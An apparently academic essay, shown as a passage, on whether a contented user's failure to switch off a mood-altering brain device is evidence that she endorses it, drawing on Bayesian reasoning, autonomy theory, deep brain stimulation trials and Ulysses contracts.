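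The third premise describes something Ruth has not done, but she may never have decided against doing it. She could have thought about the switch every morning or not at all, like the subscribers who keep paying out of habit. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes two people who stay with what they have. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension scheme but never got round to it. When the university enrols her automatically, she is glad and stays in, so her inaction fits what she already wanted. Mary's insurer starts her on a cheap health plan with thin cover, and she prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with generous cover if she had started on that.

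### How much a year of silence is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of evidence for a claim depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, relative to how likely it would be if the claim were false. Here the claim is that Ruth endorses the change, and the alternative is that she would reject it if she saw its effects clearly and could still mind them.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that each is equally likely. People who endorse the change leave the switch alone 95 per cent of the time, and the rest press it by accident or out of curiosity. Let u be the share of people who would reject the change but leave the switch alone anyway. Then

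chance that she endorses it, given that she has not pressed = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × u)

| People who would reject the change | u | Chance she endorses it if she has not pressed | Chance she endorses it if she has pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually act on their objection | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Often never get round to it | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Have lost the motive to undo it | 95% | 50% | 50% |

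An unused undo switch is good evidence of endorsement if people who reject the change would press it. Inertia alone removes most of that evidence's value. If the intervention also removes the wish to undo it, an observer learns nothing from the unused switch, because people press it equally rarely whether or not they would otherwise reject the change. The observer also can't tell from a person's record whether the intervention has had this effect, since the person may never have pressed the switch in either case.

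An observer who doesn't know which row Ruth is in can average the three rows. If they are equally likely, the chance that she endorses the change is about 61 per cent.

The provider could object that 50 per cent is too low a starting point, since most people who accept a product turn out to approve of it. With a starting point of 90 per cent, the top row would give about 98 per cent and the bottom row would still give 90. In the bottom row, the provider might be right that nine in ten users endorse the device, but the unused switch would add no evidence for that.

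Later months without a press may add little evidence that a user endorses the change, because someone who ignored the switch in March will probably ignore it in April. If users in the middle row made a fresh decision every month, twelve months without a press would raise the chance that Ruth endorses the change to over 97 per cent. But if 70 per cent of the people who would reject the change never think about the switch, the later months add almost nothing. Where the motive to undo the change is fading, the later months are even weaker evidence than the early ones, which come before the slow harms have appeared.

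### Whether distrusting contented people licenses paternalism

A defender can accept this arithmetic and still object to its consequences. If Ruth's contentment doesn't count, a doctor, a husband or a government could dismiss anyone's contentment in the same way. Ruth could never show that she was fine, because the more calmly she insisted on it, the more altered she would seem. People with power have often dismissed the satisfaction of those whose lives they wanted to change, and the doctors at Tulane could easily have dismissed a gay man's.

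Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, raise the same worry about AI systems that talk to people in a caring way. They argue that labelling some users as vulnerable stigmatises them and licenses paternalism, because the label becomes a reason to override what they say they need. They want systems to treat a person's own account of her situation as evidence rather than as a symptom.

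The objection fails because distrusting Ruth's silence does not mean concluding that she rejects the device. In the bottom row of the table, the chance that she endorses it stays at 50 per cent. If her sister took Ruth's cheerfulness as a sign of hidden harm, she would be making the provider's mistake in reverse. Like the earlier rule about cures, this result limits what the provider may cite as evidence, and Ruth keeps the device.

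Ruth has the right to decide even if her decisions are poor evidence of her welfare. Adults have the right to smoke, but that doesn't mean smoking is good for them. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, because a user under someone else's control may state her decision firmly, and a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to a chatbot may be quite satisfied. They would look instead at how the person reached the decision, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

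Part of the worry remains, because institutions can slide from "her approval proves little" to "we had better decide for her". Xu and colleagues come close to this when they propose that chatbots step in early with users who are becoming attached, on the grounds that those users don't feel that anything is wrong. They add that users must be able to contest the system's assessment and that the system should prefer reversible measures. Both limits would help Ruth if her sister or a clinic began to worry about her.

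### When later approval counts

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether approval deserves weight. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such a preference adaptive because it shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it. He also held that if someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, necessity cannot have made her want it.

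By that standard Ruth's preferences are not adaptive. She can still call her friends and the switch works, so a lack of access to them is not why she stopped caring about them. The fox is resigned to a world he can't change, whereas the device may have changed Ruth directly. Elster's idea is a good reason to distrust contentment among people with few options, but it does not apply to her.

The idea is also easy to misuse. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, cites Elizabeth Barnes's criticism of people who treat a deaf adult's preference for her own life as sour grapes. Someone who assumes deafness is a misfortune can discount every deaf person who disagrees in this way. Harman thinks deafness is worse for a child than hearing, which many deaf people dispute, but she doesn't think the contented deaf adult is making a mistake.

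Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions for autonomy, which concern how a person came to have a desire. She is autonomous with respect to the desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

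Whether Ruth passes depends on when she attends to the change. If she could have watched the whole year in advance last autumn, she would have resisted. If she had looked back at the end of each month, she might have accepted every step, as in a staged trial. The condition about self-reflection should help, but the device dulls sorrow rather than thinking, so Ruth could reflect clearly on her friends for an hour and feel nothing. Someone who cannot feel a loss seems badly placed to reflect on it, so the condition ought to count this as an inhibition, though a reader who takes reflection to be only reasoning could disagree.

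Mele points out that Christman requires rationality only when the person reflects on how the desire developed. She might therefore pass his test even if she could no longer think rationally about it. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality too. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admits that the hypothetical part of his test is a problem because accidental factors could affect what a person would have done. He also notes that someone might love playing the piano but hate how a crotchety old teacher taught her. Similarly, Ruth might be grateful for her cheerfulness but resent how she came by it, or the other way round. Christman later asked whether the person, reflecting without distortion, would feel alienated from the trait, meaning unable to fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Ruth could easily tell such a story, but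 the device would affect which stories she found acceptable.

Harman asks when "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason to do something. She was once choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. The reasoning seems sound, but a fourteen-year-old who wants to conceive a child should wait, even though, like Deborah in Pettigrew's example, she would be glad she had the child.

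One principle that would justify both arguments is that a person should now have any reasonable preference she reasonably expects to have later, provided she will be no worse placed to judge then. Something like this is plausible for beliefs, because they aim at the truth, which does not change. Harman argues that it fails for preferences, because the people we love change over time, and so does what we can reasonably prefer. The young mother is right to be glad of her child, even though she was not right to conceive when there was no child yet to love.

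The strength of a feeling doesn't show that a choice was good either. Harman imagines a woman with four children who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be fiercely glad of the fifth child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. Ruth's delight with her device could likewise be stronger than anything she would have felt about an ordinary year without it, and still not show that she chose well.

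Harman concludes that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a reason to think it is right, but other facts can defeat that reason. For example, the gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. She mentions a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be very happy with them. If she knew this in advance, her future happiness would be no reason to take the drug.

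Ruth is not as badly off as that, because she sees her situation accurately. But the causes of her gladness matter in the same way. Harman would be glad of her evening's work because the work made things better. If the device would have made Ruth glad no matter how the year went, her gladness is not evidence that she chose well or badly, as in the bottom row of the table.

The satisfaction of other users is weak evidence for the same reason, and parents' testimony about having children may be unreliable in a similar way. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine what motherhood would be like can still decide rationally by relying on other people's testimony. She discusses the objection that parents may confuse being glad their children exist with having made a good choice.

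### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Sunstein said that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein thinks this test is easy to apply when the nudge helps people do what they already wanted, as with Edna, or overcome a lack of self-control that they acknowledge. In his quick online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had some problem with self-control.

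Sunstein admits that the test is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. In one of his examples, a driver who likes talking on his phone gives up the habit after seeing vivid warnings, and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. He approves only after the warnings have changed his mind. Sunstein asks whether allowing such cases is a road to serfdom, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. He still thinks that requiring later approval rules out some options, since people would object if they disliked the result. This seems right for warnings and cafeteria menus, which leave people able to dislike things, but the test would not rule out a device that produced approval whatever else it did.

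Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that direct measures of welfare might settle such cases, though they recognise serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after the intervention. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that the question is hypothetical, asked of an idealised person who has all the relevant evidence and no bias. The idealisation matters for Ruth because her actual answers would pass. She agreed beforehand and approves now, but the original Ruth would have refused if she had known about her friends and the degree.

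Asking someone both before and after an intervention can fail even with full information. Pettigrew imagines someone who rates a future life as a parent at 128 and a life without children at 120. If he adopts a child, he will come to rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, so a nudge towards it passes both times, but he ends up with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he originally valued at 120. Someone with a strong opponent process could be in the same position, since she would always rather keep the device on than face withdrawal.

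Pettigrew's own solution is the weighted average of selves described earlier. With three quarters of the weight on the self who is choosing, parenthood comes to 99, less than 120, so the nudge fails. He also observes that someone whom a government nudged into parenthood might sincerely endorse his new aims and how he came by them, and so count as autonomous on a common liberal view. Pettigrew thinks such a nudge can still be wrong, because someone with great power over a person's life should not be shaping what he wants. A company that earns a monthly fee from Ruth's approval is open to a similar objection, even if her approval is sincere.

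### The reversal test

The sceptic may be biased as well. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They propose a test for people who object to raising or lowering some quantity, such as human intelligence. The objector should consider whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If so, the objector has to explain why the present level is best, and without a good explanation we should suspect bias.

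Suppose Ruth's sister thinks that raising Ruth's mood was a mistake. She presumably doesn't think Ruth should have been sadder last autumn, so she would have to claim that Ruth's mood then was just right, which is hard to believe when Ruth was flat with grief. Bostrom and Ord also describe a second version of this argument, in which something lowers the quantity, an intervention restores it, and the cause of the fall then disappears. Suppose a blood-pressure tablet had lowered Ruth's mood, the device had restored it, and her doctor then stopped the tablet. If nobody would want to turn the device down to keep her from becoming happier than before, the extra happiness was probably good for her all along.

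The sister can reasonably answer that she objects to the lost friendships, not the cheerfulness. She might well be pleased if Ruth cared more about her friends than she did before, in which case she isn't defending the old level of caring. The test applies to one quantity at a time, and the device has changed at least two. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. They accept that the burden of changing, or a risk of large losses, can justify leaving things alone, and that the test is less decisive for very large changes.

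The test is still useful for challenging anyone who discounts Ruth's contentment. If the sister would have accepted the same contentment as proof of success had Ruth finished her degree, she is judging the outcome and using the argument about motive to hide that.

But status quo bias also weakens the provider's case, because the device has been Ruth's status quo for a year. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability, 60 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58 per cent of those with the unreliable one chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6 per cent of each group chose the other group's arrangement. In another study, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap them. About 90 per cent kept what they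 had, though Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts. If people tend to keep whichever arrangement they already have, then keeping a mood device shows little about whether it suits them.

### Evidence other than silence

The study of several hundred users suggested earlier could also measure how strongly an unused switch indicates that a user is doing well. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as doing badly, then compare how often users doing well and users doing badly turn the device off. If 5 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second did so, the provider would have to stop citing the unused switch as evidence of endorsement. If the second figure were 40 per cent, an observer who began with a 50 per cent chance that a user was doing well could raise it only to about 61 per cent on learning that the user had left the device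 on. Researchers can observe who is doing badly, which is close to, but not quite the same as, who would reject the change.

Small uses of the control would be better evidence of whether Ruth endorses the change than a year of leaving it alone. Suppose that on the anniversary of her father's death she turned the device down for the evening because she wanted to miss him properly. This would show that she could still want to feel sorrow, which the device dulls. If 60 per cent of users who endorse the change would do something like this, and only 20 per cent of those who do not, that evening would raise the probability that she endorses it from 50 to 75 per cent. Turning the device down because of a headache would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that she still wants to avoid headaches.

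Her reasons are also evidence, if someone asks for them well. An interviewer could ask what she has lost because of the device, what would make her stop using it, and whether she has ever come close to stopping. If she endorses the change, she should be able to mention the friends without prompting and describe an outcome she would not accept. Fluent reasons don't prove much by themselves, so the most useful step would be to compare her answers with what she said before the device, as with the repeated questions that Pugh and colleagues proposed for patients.

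Other people can report what Ruth wouldn't notice, and the record of her year doesn't depend on her mood. If she had kept her friends, finished the degree and slept well, people could argue that the device was good for her without relying on her silence. Her sister may dislike the new Ruth for her own reasons, so her view needs checking against those of Ruth's friends and college. All of this evidence comes from the people around Ruth, or from Ruth while the device is running or has only just been turned down. Ruth could also give her view after stopping the device for long enough that its effects had faded, but she would first need a reason to stop.

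## Returning to the earlier state before consent is renewed

A rule could supply that reason. The device would switch itself off on a date fixed before Ruth began using it. Once its effects had faded, somebody would ask whether she wanted it back, and it would restart only if she said yes. The renewal dates described earlier would let her renew while the current was running, whereas this rule would require her to decide without it.

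The length of the wait matters a good deal. Ruth's mood would fade within a day or so, but the second day may be a bad time to ask her. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* reports that switching off long-term stimulation for just an hour strongly changes animals' brain activity in ways that look like a rebound, and that patients relapse slowly over about a week. On the second day, Ruth might still have some of the benefit, or she might be in the middle of a rebound.

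The procedure also depends on Ruth caring about her friends again, which may take longer than the drop in her mood. A provider could measure how long this takes by asking volunteers, every day after they stop the intervention, how much they care about the same few things, and noting when their answers stop changing.

### Patients who answer differently with the current on and off

Meier and D'Sa worked out a similar check for patients with brain stimulators who face a decision about another treatment. They distinguish threshold effects, which affect whether a patient has the capacity to decide, from supra-threshold effects, which affect what a capable patient chooses.

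Switching off a stimulator can move a patient across the threshold for capacity in either direction. The manic Parkinson's patient described earlier had capacity only with his stimulator off. Meier and D'Sa also describe a hypothetical patient, Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. Without it, she has seizures that make it hard to remember and weigh what doctors tell her. Meier and D'Sa therefore want doctors to switch the device on if it is off, or off if it is on, at least once whenever a patient seems to lack capacity. English law already expects people to take all practicable steps to help a patient decide for herself.

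Meier and D'Sa's example of a supra-threshold effect is a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Her surgeons offer a simple operation that would make her life easier but leave the cancer, or a harder one that might remove it. Her stimulator lowers her mood. With the current on, she finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable, and with it off, she feels able to face them. She passes the test of capacity in both states. They think doctors should offer such patients a chance to decide again in the other state. If the two decisions match, nothing more needs doing, and if they differ, doctors could settle the matter in five ways.

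1. They could follow the answer she gives in the device's usual state. She will probably live with the result in that state, so she is more likely to accept it. But her usual state may change, for example if doctors have to reduce the stimulation and her older preferences return.
2. They could follow her latest answer. She has had the most time to think and take advice, and clinics often work this way already. But it is a snapshot, and medical tests may have required an unusual setting when she gave it.
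3. They could follow her earliest answer, which she will often have given in the usual state. But she had the least information then, and the timing depended only on when she sought treatment. The law would also have to change, because an earlier decision does not bind a patient who has capacity.
4. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state. Doctors would record her reasons word for word, switch the device, wait, ask again, and only then let her read what she said before. This takes a lot of clinicians' time, and she may be unable to tell which of her reasons came from the current.
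5. They could change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states. But medicine may have no suitable alternative, and doctors might narrow the options until she was merely agreeing to their plan.

Some of these rules work much worse for Ruth because her decision is about the device itself. Her device has been on all year, so following the answer she gives in its usual state would mean asking her only while it was influencing her. If her latest answer counted, whoever chose when to ask could largely choose the answer. Her earliest answer was the yes she gave last autumn, before she knew what would happen to her friendships. Changing the offer is more promising, since in both states she might accept a lower setting or a device that was off at weekends.

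Showing Ruth her reasons would at least tell her that the device had affected her judgement, but it might not settle anything. If she read her off-state reasons with the current on, she would be judging them under its influence. Meier and D'Sa point out that doctors would then have to switch the device off again so she could judge her on-state reasons without it. If her answers still differed, she would have no neutral first-person viewpoint from which to weigh them, because she is always either under stimulation or not.

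Meier and D'Sa consider whether a clinician could judge neutrally by checking which answer better fits the patient's life story. But patients often can't describe how stimulation has changed them, and few clinicians know a patient well enough to notice a subtle break in that story. A relative might notice, but would bring their own views, and a capable patient would have to agree to involve them. Meier and D'Sa don't choose among the five, since that would mean taking a position on what an authentic preference is. They think it is more urgent that doctors start checking at all.

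The lack of a neutral viewpoint need not prevent a sensible choice between Ruth's two answers. Nobody can decide how much to drink from a state that is neither sober nor drunk, yet people sensibly trust the sober decision because they have plenty of evidence that sober people judge the consequences of drinking better. Choosing between Ruth's answers likewise requires evidence about which state is better for judging the matter in question, and the better state could vary from one matter to another. Without the device, she is probably a better judge of what losing two friends means, because she can feel the loss. With it, she may be a better judge of whether an evening class is worth the effort, because low mood makes most things seem pointless.

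*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* includes an interview with a patient who had become sloppy and, to his own and his family's surprise, did not care at all. Another patient had become less interested in other people and regretted it. She could judge the change while the stimulation was on, but he might have needed it turned off to find out whether he minded.

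Meier and D'Sa set two limits on their proposal. First, it is poorly suited to psychiatric stimulation, because switching the device off could cause extreme distress or make patients a danger to themselves or others. Second, clinicians may only inform, discuss and recommend, so a capable patient may refuse the check without losing her right to decide. Both limits are serious for a device like Ruth's, which is meant to change mood and leaves her capable throughout.

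### What happened when researchers switched the current off

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Anterior Limb of the Internal Capsule* (Bergfeld, Mantione and colleagues, 2016) describes 25 people who had electrodes implanted for depression that had resisted other treatments. After about a year of adjusting the settings, ten had improved by at least half on a standard depression scale. Sixteen patients, nine of whom had responded, then had one period with the current on and one with it off, in random order and without knowing which was which. Their average score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off, where a higher score means worse depression, compared with 22.2 for all 25 patients before surgery.

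The off periods therefore took patients roughly back to where they had started, with no obvious sign that they ended up worse. This is only weak evidence against a strong opponent process, because the two averages come from different numbers of patients. The off periods also showed who was benefiting. *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum*, a review, reports that stopping the stimulation made responders worse but not the others, so non-responders could have given it up and lost little.

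Getting this information was hard on patients. *Diepe hersenstimulatie als behandeling voor therapieresistente depressie* (Bergfeld and Denys, 2016), a short Dutch account of the trial, gives the length of each period as one to six weeks. Runia, van de Mortel and colleagues (2023), who scanned some of the patients' brains, explain in *Reward circuit function and treatment outcome following vALIC deep brain stimulation* that a patient could move on early by asking to, or if the doctors thought it necessary and the patient's score was at least 15. Because of these early moves, the scans at the end of the two periods were only about 21 days apart on average. Asking to leave the off period is close to renewing consent, but the trial mainly measured symptoms, and a request made to escape misery is weak evidence of what the patient would otherwise think of the treatment.

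An unplanned return did one patient much more harm. In *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* (2019), van der Wal, Bergfeld and colleagues followed the same group for another year. The patient had responded very well, but relapsed for 27 weeks because the stimulator's battery had run down, and developed suicidal thoughts. After doctors replaced the battery, the patient took several months to recover fully. Four of the 25 patients had attempted suicide during the first year. Bergfeld and Denys could not link the attempts to the stimulation, but the attempts show how dangerous a relapse could be for people this ill.

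Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder relapsed quickly too. De Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, switched off the stimulators of 15 people who had used them for over a year. Within a week, their obsessions, anxiety and depression had worsened from mild or moderate to severe. Half an hour after the current came back on, they rated their obsessions 51 per cent lower and their depression 48 per cent lower. The patients knew when the current was on, so expectation may explain part of the relief.

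Five of the 15 had never benefited much from the treatment, yet three of them reported that their symptoms had at least halved within two hours of the restart. Another participant switched the stimulator off every evening and on again every morning, because the restart brought a temporary lift that eased the day's compulsions. The hours after a restart are therefore a poor time to ask anyone whether an intervention is good for them. If Ruth tried the device again for an afternoon before answering, she might be judging the relief of going back to it.

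Raymaekers, Luyten and colleagues (2017), in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, first compared a week of stimulation with a week without it, then ran a second comparison with two-month periods. A week would probably be enough for Ruth's grief to come back. It would tell her less about how she would live without the device, because she might need a month just to ring her friends and find out whether they still wanted to see her.

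### Four weeks without Facebook

People can leave social media for a month with much less risk. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported greater wellbeing.

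After the four weeks, participants used Facebook much less than they otherwise would have, and the effect persisted. They also put a lower money value on it. The researchers conclude that the usual measure of a product's benefit, how much people would have to be paid to give it up, may overstate the benefit of Facebook.

The Facebook experiment is the nearest thing to evidence that a return to an earlier state can change a person's answer. The participants could easily have left Facebook before the experiment but had not, and after a month away they valued it less. They may have learned something they could only learn by leaving, such as how pleasant it was to see more of their friends. Or a habit may have weakened, or four weeks away may have changed their tastes just as years of use had. If their tastes changed, the lower value is no more accurate than the higher one. The rise in their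 wellbeing favours the first explanation, since people who had merely lost a taste for Facebook would not necessarily feel better without it.

The participants kept using Facebook to some extent, so they had not concluded that it was worthless. They had lost some news, which they might reasonably have wanted back. A return can end in partial use, and Ruth might come back from hers wanting the device only for the winter.

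### How a return can mislead

A person's baseline may have improved since she agreed to the intervention. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes a man whose symptom score fell from 22 to 3 after three months of stimulation. Three months later, at a routine check, his psychiatrist discovered that the stimulator's battery had run out long before. He was still well and was planning to go back to work. If asked whether to continue the stimulation, he would very likely have said yes, comparing himself with how ill he had been. The accident showed that he could manage without it, at least for some time.

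The device may instead have made Ruth's baseline worse. She has two fewer friends, and may want the device back mainly to dull a loss it caused. Her test makes the device seem more helpful the more it has harmed her life.

Memory will also affect Ruth's answer. She will remember being cheerful, and like the German patient she may ask for more of it. Going back reminds a person who has forgotten what baseline was like, which is one of the best arguments for returns, but she will still remember the treated state. Meier and D'Sa make the same point about their patients, whose experiences with the current on will influence what they say with it off.

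Returning someone to an earlier state also tests only the influences that are removed. Beeker and colleagues describe a man with Parkinson's disease, known for his stinginess, who began gambling within a month of starting stimulation and had to sell his house. The urge stopped when his doctors changed his medication and continued the stimulation. Switching off only the stimulator might have led them to the wrong conclusion. If Ruth's provider also runs the AI system that talks to her every day, a proper return would have to pause both the intervention and the AI system.

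Sometimes a patient is less competent to decide when the intervention is off, though this is less common in depression than people assume. Beeker and colleagues cite research on depressed hospital patients in which only 5.4 per cent had impaired understanding of information about their treatment and 7.6 per cent had impaired reasoning. But they argue that depression makes it hard for people to act on what they want. A depressed person may sincerely wish to get up and see friends, but stay in bed. After returning to the earlier state, such a person could want her treatment back and never ask for it. Someone therefore has to ask her, and doctors should not treat her silence as a refusal.

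Returning users to the earlier state is crueller and less informative when it causes withdrawal. Suppose that, with the device off, 90 per cent of the users it was helping ask for it back, and 40 per cent of those it was harming do so. An observer who initially thought a user was equally likely to be in either group would put the chance that the device was helping at 69 per cent after a yes and 14 per cent after a no. This is much better evidence than the user's leaving the switch alone for a year. Now suppose that stopping is so unpleasant that 95 per cent of those being helped and 90 per cent of those being harmed ask for the device back. A yes then raises the chance only to 51 per cent. Waiting until withdrawal had passed would make the answer almost as informative as before, but people whom the device was helping would suffer for weeks.

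### How often to ask

The right interval depends on how much a return costs and how likely the device is to have become harmful since the last one. Suppose that each year there is a one in five chance that the device starts to harm Ruth in a way she would not object to with it on, that the harm costs her 10 a year, and that a return always reveals it. Harm that begins at a random moment will continue, on average, for half the gap between returns. If the gap is T years and each return costs c, returns and hidden harm together cost her about

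c/T + (0.2 × 10 × T)/2 = c/T + T

a year, which is lowest when T is the square root of c.

| What one return is like | Cost of one return | Best gap | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat weekend | 0.04 | About 10 weeks | 0.4 |
| A bad week or so | 0.25 | 6 months | 1 |
| Five weeks of withdrawal | 1 | 1 year | 2 |
| A relapse of about five months | 4 | 2 years | 4 |

The figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that a return always reveals harm. But the table shows that the interval between returns should grow more slowly than the burden of each return. If a return is four times as burdensome, it should happen half as often. If the yearly chance of harm fell to one in twenty, perhaps because Ruth had come through several returns well, every interval in the table would double.

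Ruth's returns would probably resemble the first or second row. Two in her first year might have revealed that she was losing her friendships while somebody was still ringing her. For the patients who responded in Bergfeld's trial, even the last row is too optimistic, because it leaves out the risk of suicide. Scheduled returns are hard to justify for them, and their doctors would do better to rely on relatives, records of daily life and small reductions in the current.

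### When the answers keep differing

Restarting the device only if Ruth consents again favors her judgment with the device off over her judgment with it on. That seems right for a device sold to someone who is not ill. If she refuses by mistake, she will be flatter than she need be, but she can change her mind the next week. She may not discover that consenting was a mistake until she next returns to the earlier state.

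For a severely depressed patient the risks are reversed, since a mistaken no could be fatal. After she returns to her earlier state, her treatment should resume unless she clearly refuses it. If she does refuse, her doctors should carefully discuss her reasons with her, and if she has capacity and still refuses, they must respect that. They should also check what she is hoping for, as the case of the woman who hoped to be the one in 3,000 to die from electroconvulsive therapy shows.

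People may also want to stop while the device is on and want it back when it is off, as Portenoy's patient did. Neither answer is obviously the considered one, but the pattern suggests withdrawal or craving. The remedy is to taper use of the device rather than repeatedly returning the person to the earlier state.

If Ruth said yes with the device on and no with it off at two returns in a row, a third would probably add nothing, because the same two states would produce the same two answers. Her provider should then change the offer, perhaps to half the current or to going without the device on days she sees people, and see whether her two answers then agreed. If no version satisfied her in both states, the device should stay off, for the reason already given. Her sister could reasonably object that this leaves Ruth with a flatter life because of what she said while grieving. It does, but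 Ruth can ask for the device again in the spring, when her grief may have eased, and she will still know what she is asking for.

### When she refuses to go back

All this assumes that Ruth returns to her earlier state. While she is contented, she has good reason to refuse, since she would have to feel worse to answer a question she thinks she has already answered. Many people who are well on an antidepressant would also refuse, and the ANTLER trial suggests that some of them would be right to.

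A doctor can't insist, but a company doesn't have to sell a device that never stops. It could build the dates into the product, so that the current goes off unless someone intervenes, and tell Ruth this before she buys. Nobody would have to override a medical decision, and Ruth could choose a different product if she disliked the terms. But a provider with a contented, paying customer will be tempted to offer her a way to skip the date, and she will accept it.

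Ruth could have closed that loophole by agreeing last autumn that no later request of hers should cancel a return. It would have seemed a sensible precaution, with no drawback at the time. When the date came, though, she would be cheerful, capable and unwilling, and the provider would have to decide whether her earlier agreement still counted.

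## Binding oneself in advance: Ulysses contracts and psychiatric advance directives

If Ruth had agreed last autumn that no later request of hers could cancel a return, she would have made a Ulysses contract. Jon Elster's 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* made Homer's story the standard example of self-binding, and the economist Thomas Schelling collected modern cases. Some need only a trick, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed, while others need another person. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to the addiction and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address his to his licensing board. If a random test later found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter.

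An arrangement like this has an earlier self who decides, a change of mind she foresees, a trigger that puts it into force, and an enforcer who ignores her later protests. Ulysses was well placed on all four. He knew what the Sirens did to sailors, the trigger was the song itself, and his crew had wax in their ears, so the song couldn't change their minds too. In Denver the trigger was a laboratory result, which left little to argue about. Ruth's trigger would be a date, and her enforcer would be a provider that loses a customer if she decides not to resume. She would protest calmly and give sensible reasons.

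### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

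Most people would keep such a promise if the later request came from clouded judgement. When a smoker asks a friend never to give him a cigarette, even if he begs, the friend can reasonably ignore the begging. Parfit puts this down to addiction, and he treats extreme pain, stress and Ulysses' temptation in the same way. But most people think a person with clear judgement can always release others from promises they made to him, and the middle-aged Russian, though cynical, is perfectly lucid.

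His wife can therefore refuse him only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe this. On his view, being the same person over time consists of bodily and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections can weaken. She may regard the young man she married as gone, and her husband as a later self. Nobody could then release her from her promise, just as nobody could release her from a promise to help a friend's children once the friend had died.

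*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that this reasoning undermines itself. On Parfit's principles, a person's promise cannot bind his later self any more than it can bind a stranger. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the estate belongs to him, and the young man had no right to give it away. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her own promise may have lapsed. And if her husband's loss of his ideals counts as his death, she is now his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

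A couple could avoid the last problem by wording their vows to cover later selves, but the point about the estate is harder to answer, and it applies to Ruth's provider. If the device has made her a different self, she can't release the provider from its promise to the earlier Ruth, but the earlier Ruth had no authority over her. Otherwise, she is the person who received the promise and can cancel it. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* makes a related argument about dementia, that a directive loses authority as the patient's connection to the person who wrote it weakens. Ruth has the same memories, the same sister and presumably most of the same opinions, so she is probably the person who received the promise.

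Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, offers a different account of what joins the earlier Ruth to the later one. A person has one body to act with, and her career, friendships and plans take years, so she has to treat her future self as herself to pursue them. This gives earlier decisions some standing, because Ruth could never finish a degree if she started afresh each month. It seems to give the later Ruth standing too, because long plans need her cooperation and people revise their plans as they go.

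### Dworkin, Dresser and the contented patient

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) favored the view that we should respect people's decisions because autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own values. He thought that people usually knowing their own interests best could not be the only reason, since we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't. On the view he favored, a person can also decide what should happen to her after she can no longer decide, which Dworkin called precedent autonomy.

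Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness, and who then pleads for blood when he needs it. If he is competent, Dworkin says, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that caused the bleeding has also deranged him, Dworkin thinks that a transfusion would violate his autonomy if he would recover his reason and be appalled, because he was in no state to change his mind.

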